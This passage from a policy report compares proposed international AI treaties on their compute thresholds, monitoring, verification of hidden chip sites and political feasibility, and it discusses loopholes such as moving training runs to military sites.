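| Scher and colleagues | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²², and 120 days to register chips | Technical details, the boundaries of banned research, and when the halt ends | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Audits above a compute threshold, and a power to pause | What risk is unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes |
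| Villalobos and Maas | Specific duties where states already converge | Most other duties | Later protocols |
| Ebner and colleagues | Very little at first | Definitions, and most duties | An international organisation that develops standards |
| Strategic Foresight Group, as described by GCSP | Four dangers and a window of about 72 hours for reports | The exact compute threshold | Reviews as algorithms improve |

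The Strategic Foresight Group's compute threshold is ambiguous even though it is numerical. The group suggests a band from roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with capabilities well beyond what came before. The training run in the example falls inside the band. A government that applies the lower end would count the run from day 29, while one that applies the upper end would never count it, because reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take 289 days. Even the stricter government would have to wait for the finished model to see whether it met the capability condition.

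Scher and colleagues set much lower limits than most. The example run would pass their 10²² threshold in about four minutes and their 10²⁴ ban in about seven hours. A rule that applied only when a developer crossed a limit would be useless, so they require approval in advance.

Yet their draft also contains some very open language. It bans or controls research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, a phrase that two scientists could easily interpret differently. The technical body would draw the boundary and keep a list of approved training methods, and developers could use only those methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. The list settles many disputes in advance, because an unapproved method is off limits even if its inventor thinks it is harmless. Similarly, a developer that exceeds the limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody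 has to prove its intent.

At the other extreme, Ebner and colleagues recommend non-binding risk classifications and shared frameworks for incident reporting, to build trust before governments attempt anything stronger. These measures would be considerably easier to adopt, and a common definition of an incident would be useful in a later treaty, but they would not slow training runs in the meantime.

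The hybrid that Villalobos and Maas favour seems to fit the five commitments best. States could immediately adopt a firm duty to report a few types of incident and, if enough of them agreed, a duty to give notice of the largest training runs. They could leave limits to a later protocol, but they might never negotiate it.

Companies are already testing a version of this approach. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI then offered its loss measurements as a contribution to the standards companies had promised in the accord. By 4 December, Anthropic had published its own loss curve and its objections. In little more than two months, the two rivals had gone from general promises to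 arguing about a specific measure. They had not agreed on a limit, though, and because both are American, they could discuss the measure without involving a foreign government.

### Would governments accept any of this?

The most obvious objection is that governments lack the political will to adopt the draft by Scher and colleagues, who concede this but think it would change if leaders understood the danger. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and building up in stages. GCSP is more hopeful because governments already worry about the same four dangers and many have chosen thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP. But most of its evidence is of countries making similar rules separately. Each country can relax its rules whenever it likes, and the American executive order rejects mandatory licensing outright.

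Experts consulted by Ebner and colleagues named four main barriers: low political priority, a lack of legal authority, a lack of technical knowledge, and conflicting interests. Ambiguous wording can help with conflicting interests, at least until someone has to apply the text, but it can't give a ministry engineers or the legal power to inspect a data centre.

Verification looks more feasible for high thresholds than for low ones. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-type chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000. At the rate in the example, a developer with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10²⁴. A secret site that small hardly matters if the limit is 10²⁶, but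 governments would need to find such sites to enforce a much stricter limit, or one that they lower as algorithms improve.

Training may also become less important than what existing models do. Scher and colleagues wrote when models didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They warned that if this changed, governments would have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. According to Lorica, Pachocki now thinks AI could help discover a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. Monitoring every use of a model for forbidden research would be far more intrusive than counting FLOP, and it is unclear whether anyone could do it reliably.

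Military data centres are another obstacle. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors use less intrusive methods at sites that are sensitive for national security, because otherwise armies and intelligence agencies would resist the whole agreement. But they don't define how much less intrusive. That ambiguity would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also provide the easiest way round it, because a government could continue a forbidden run by moving it to a military site.
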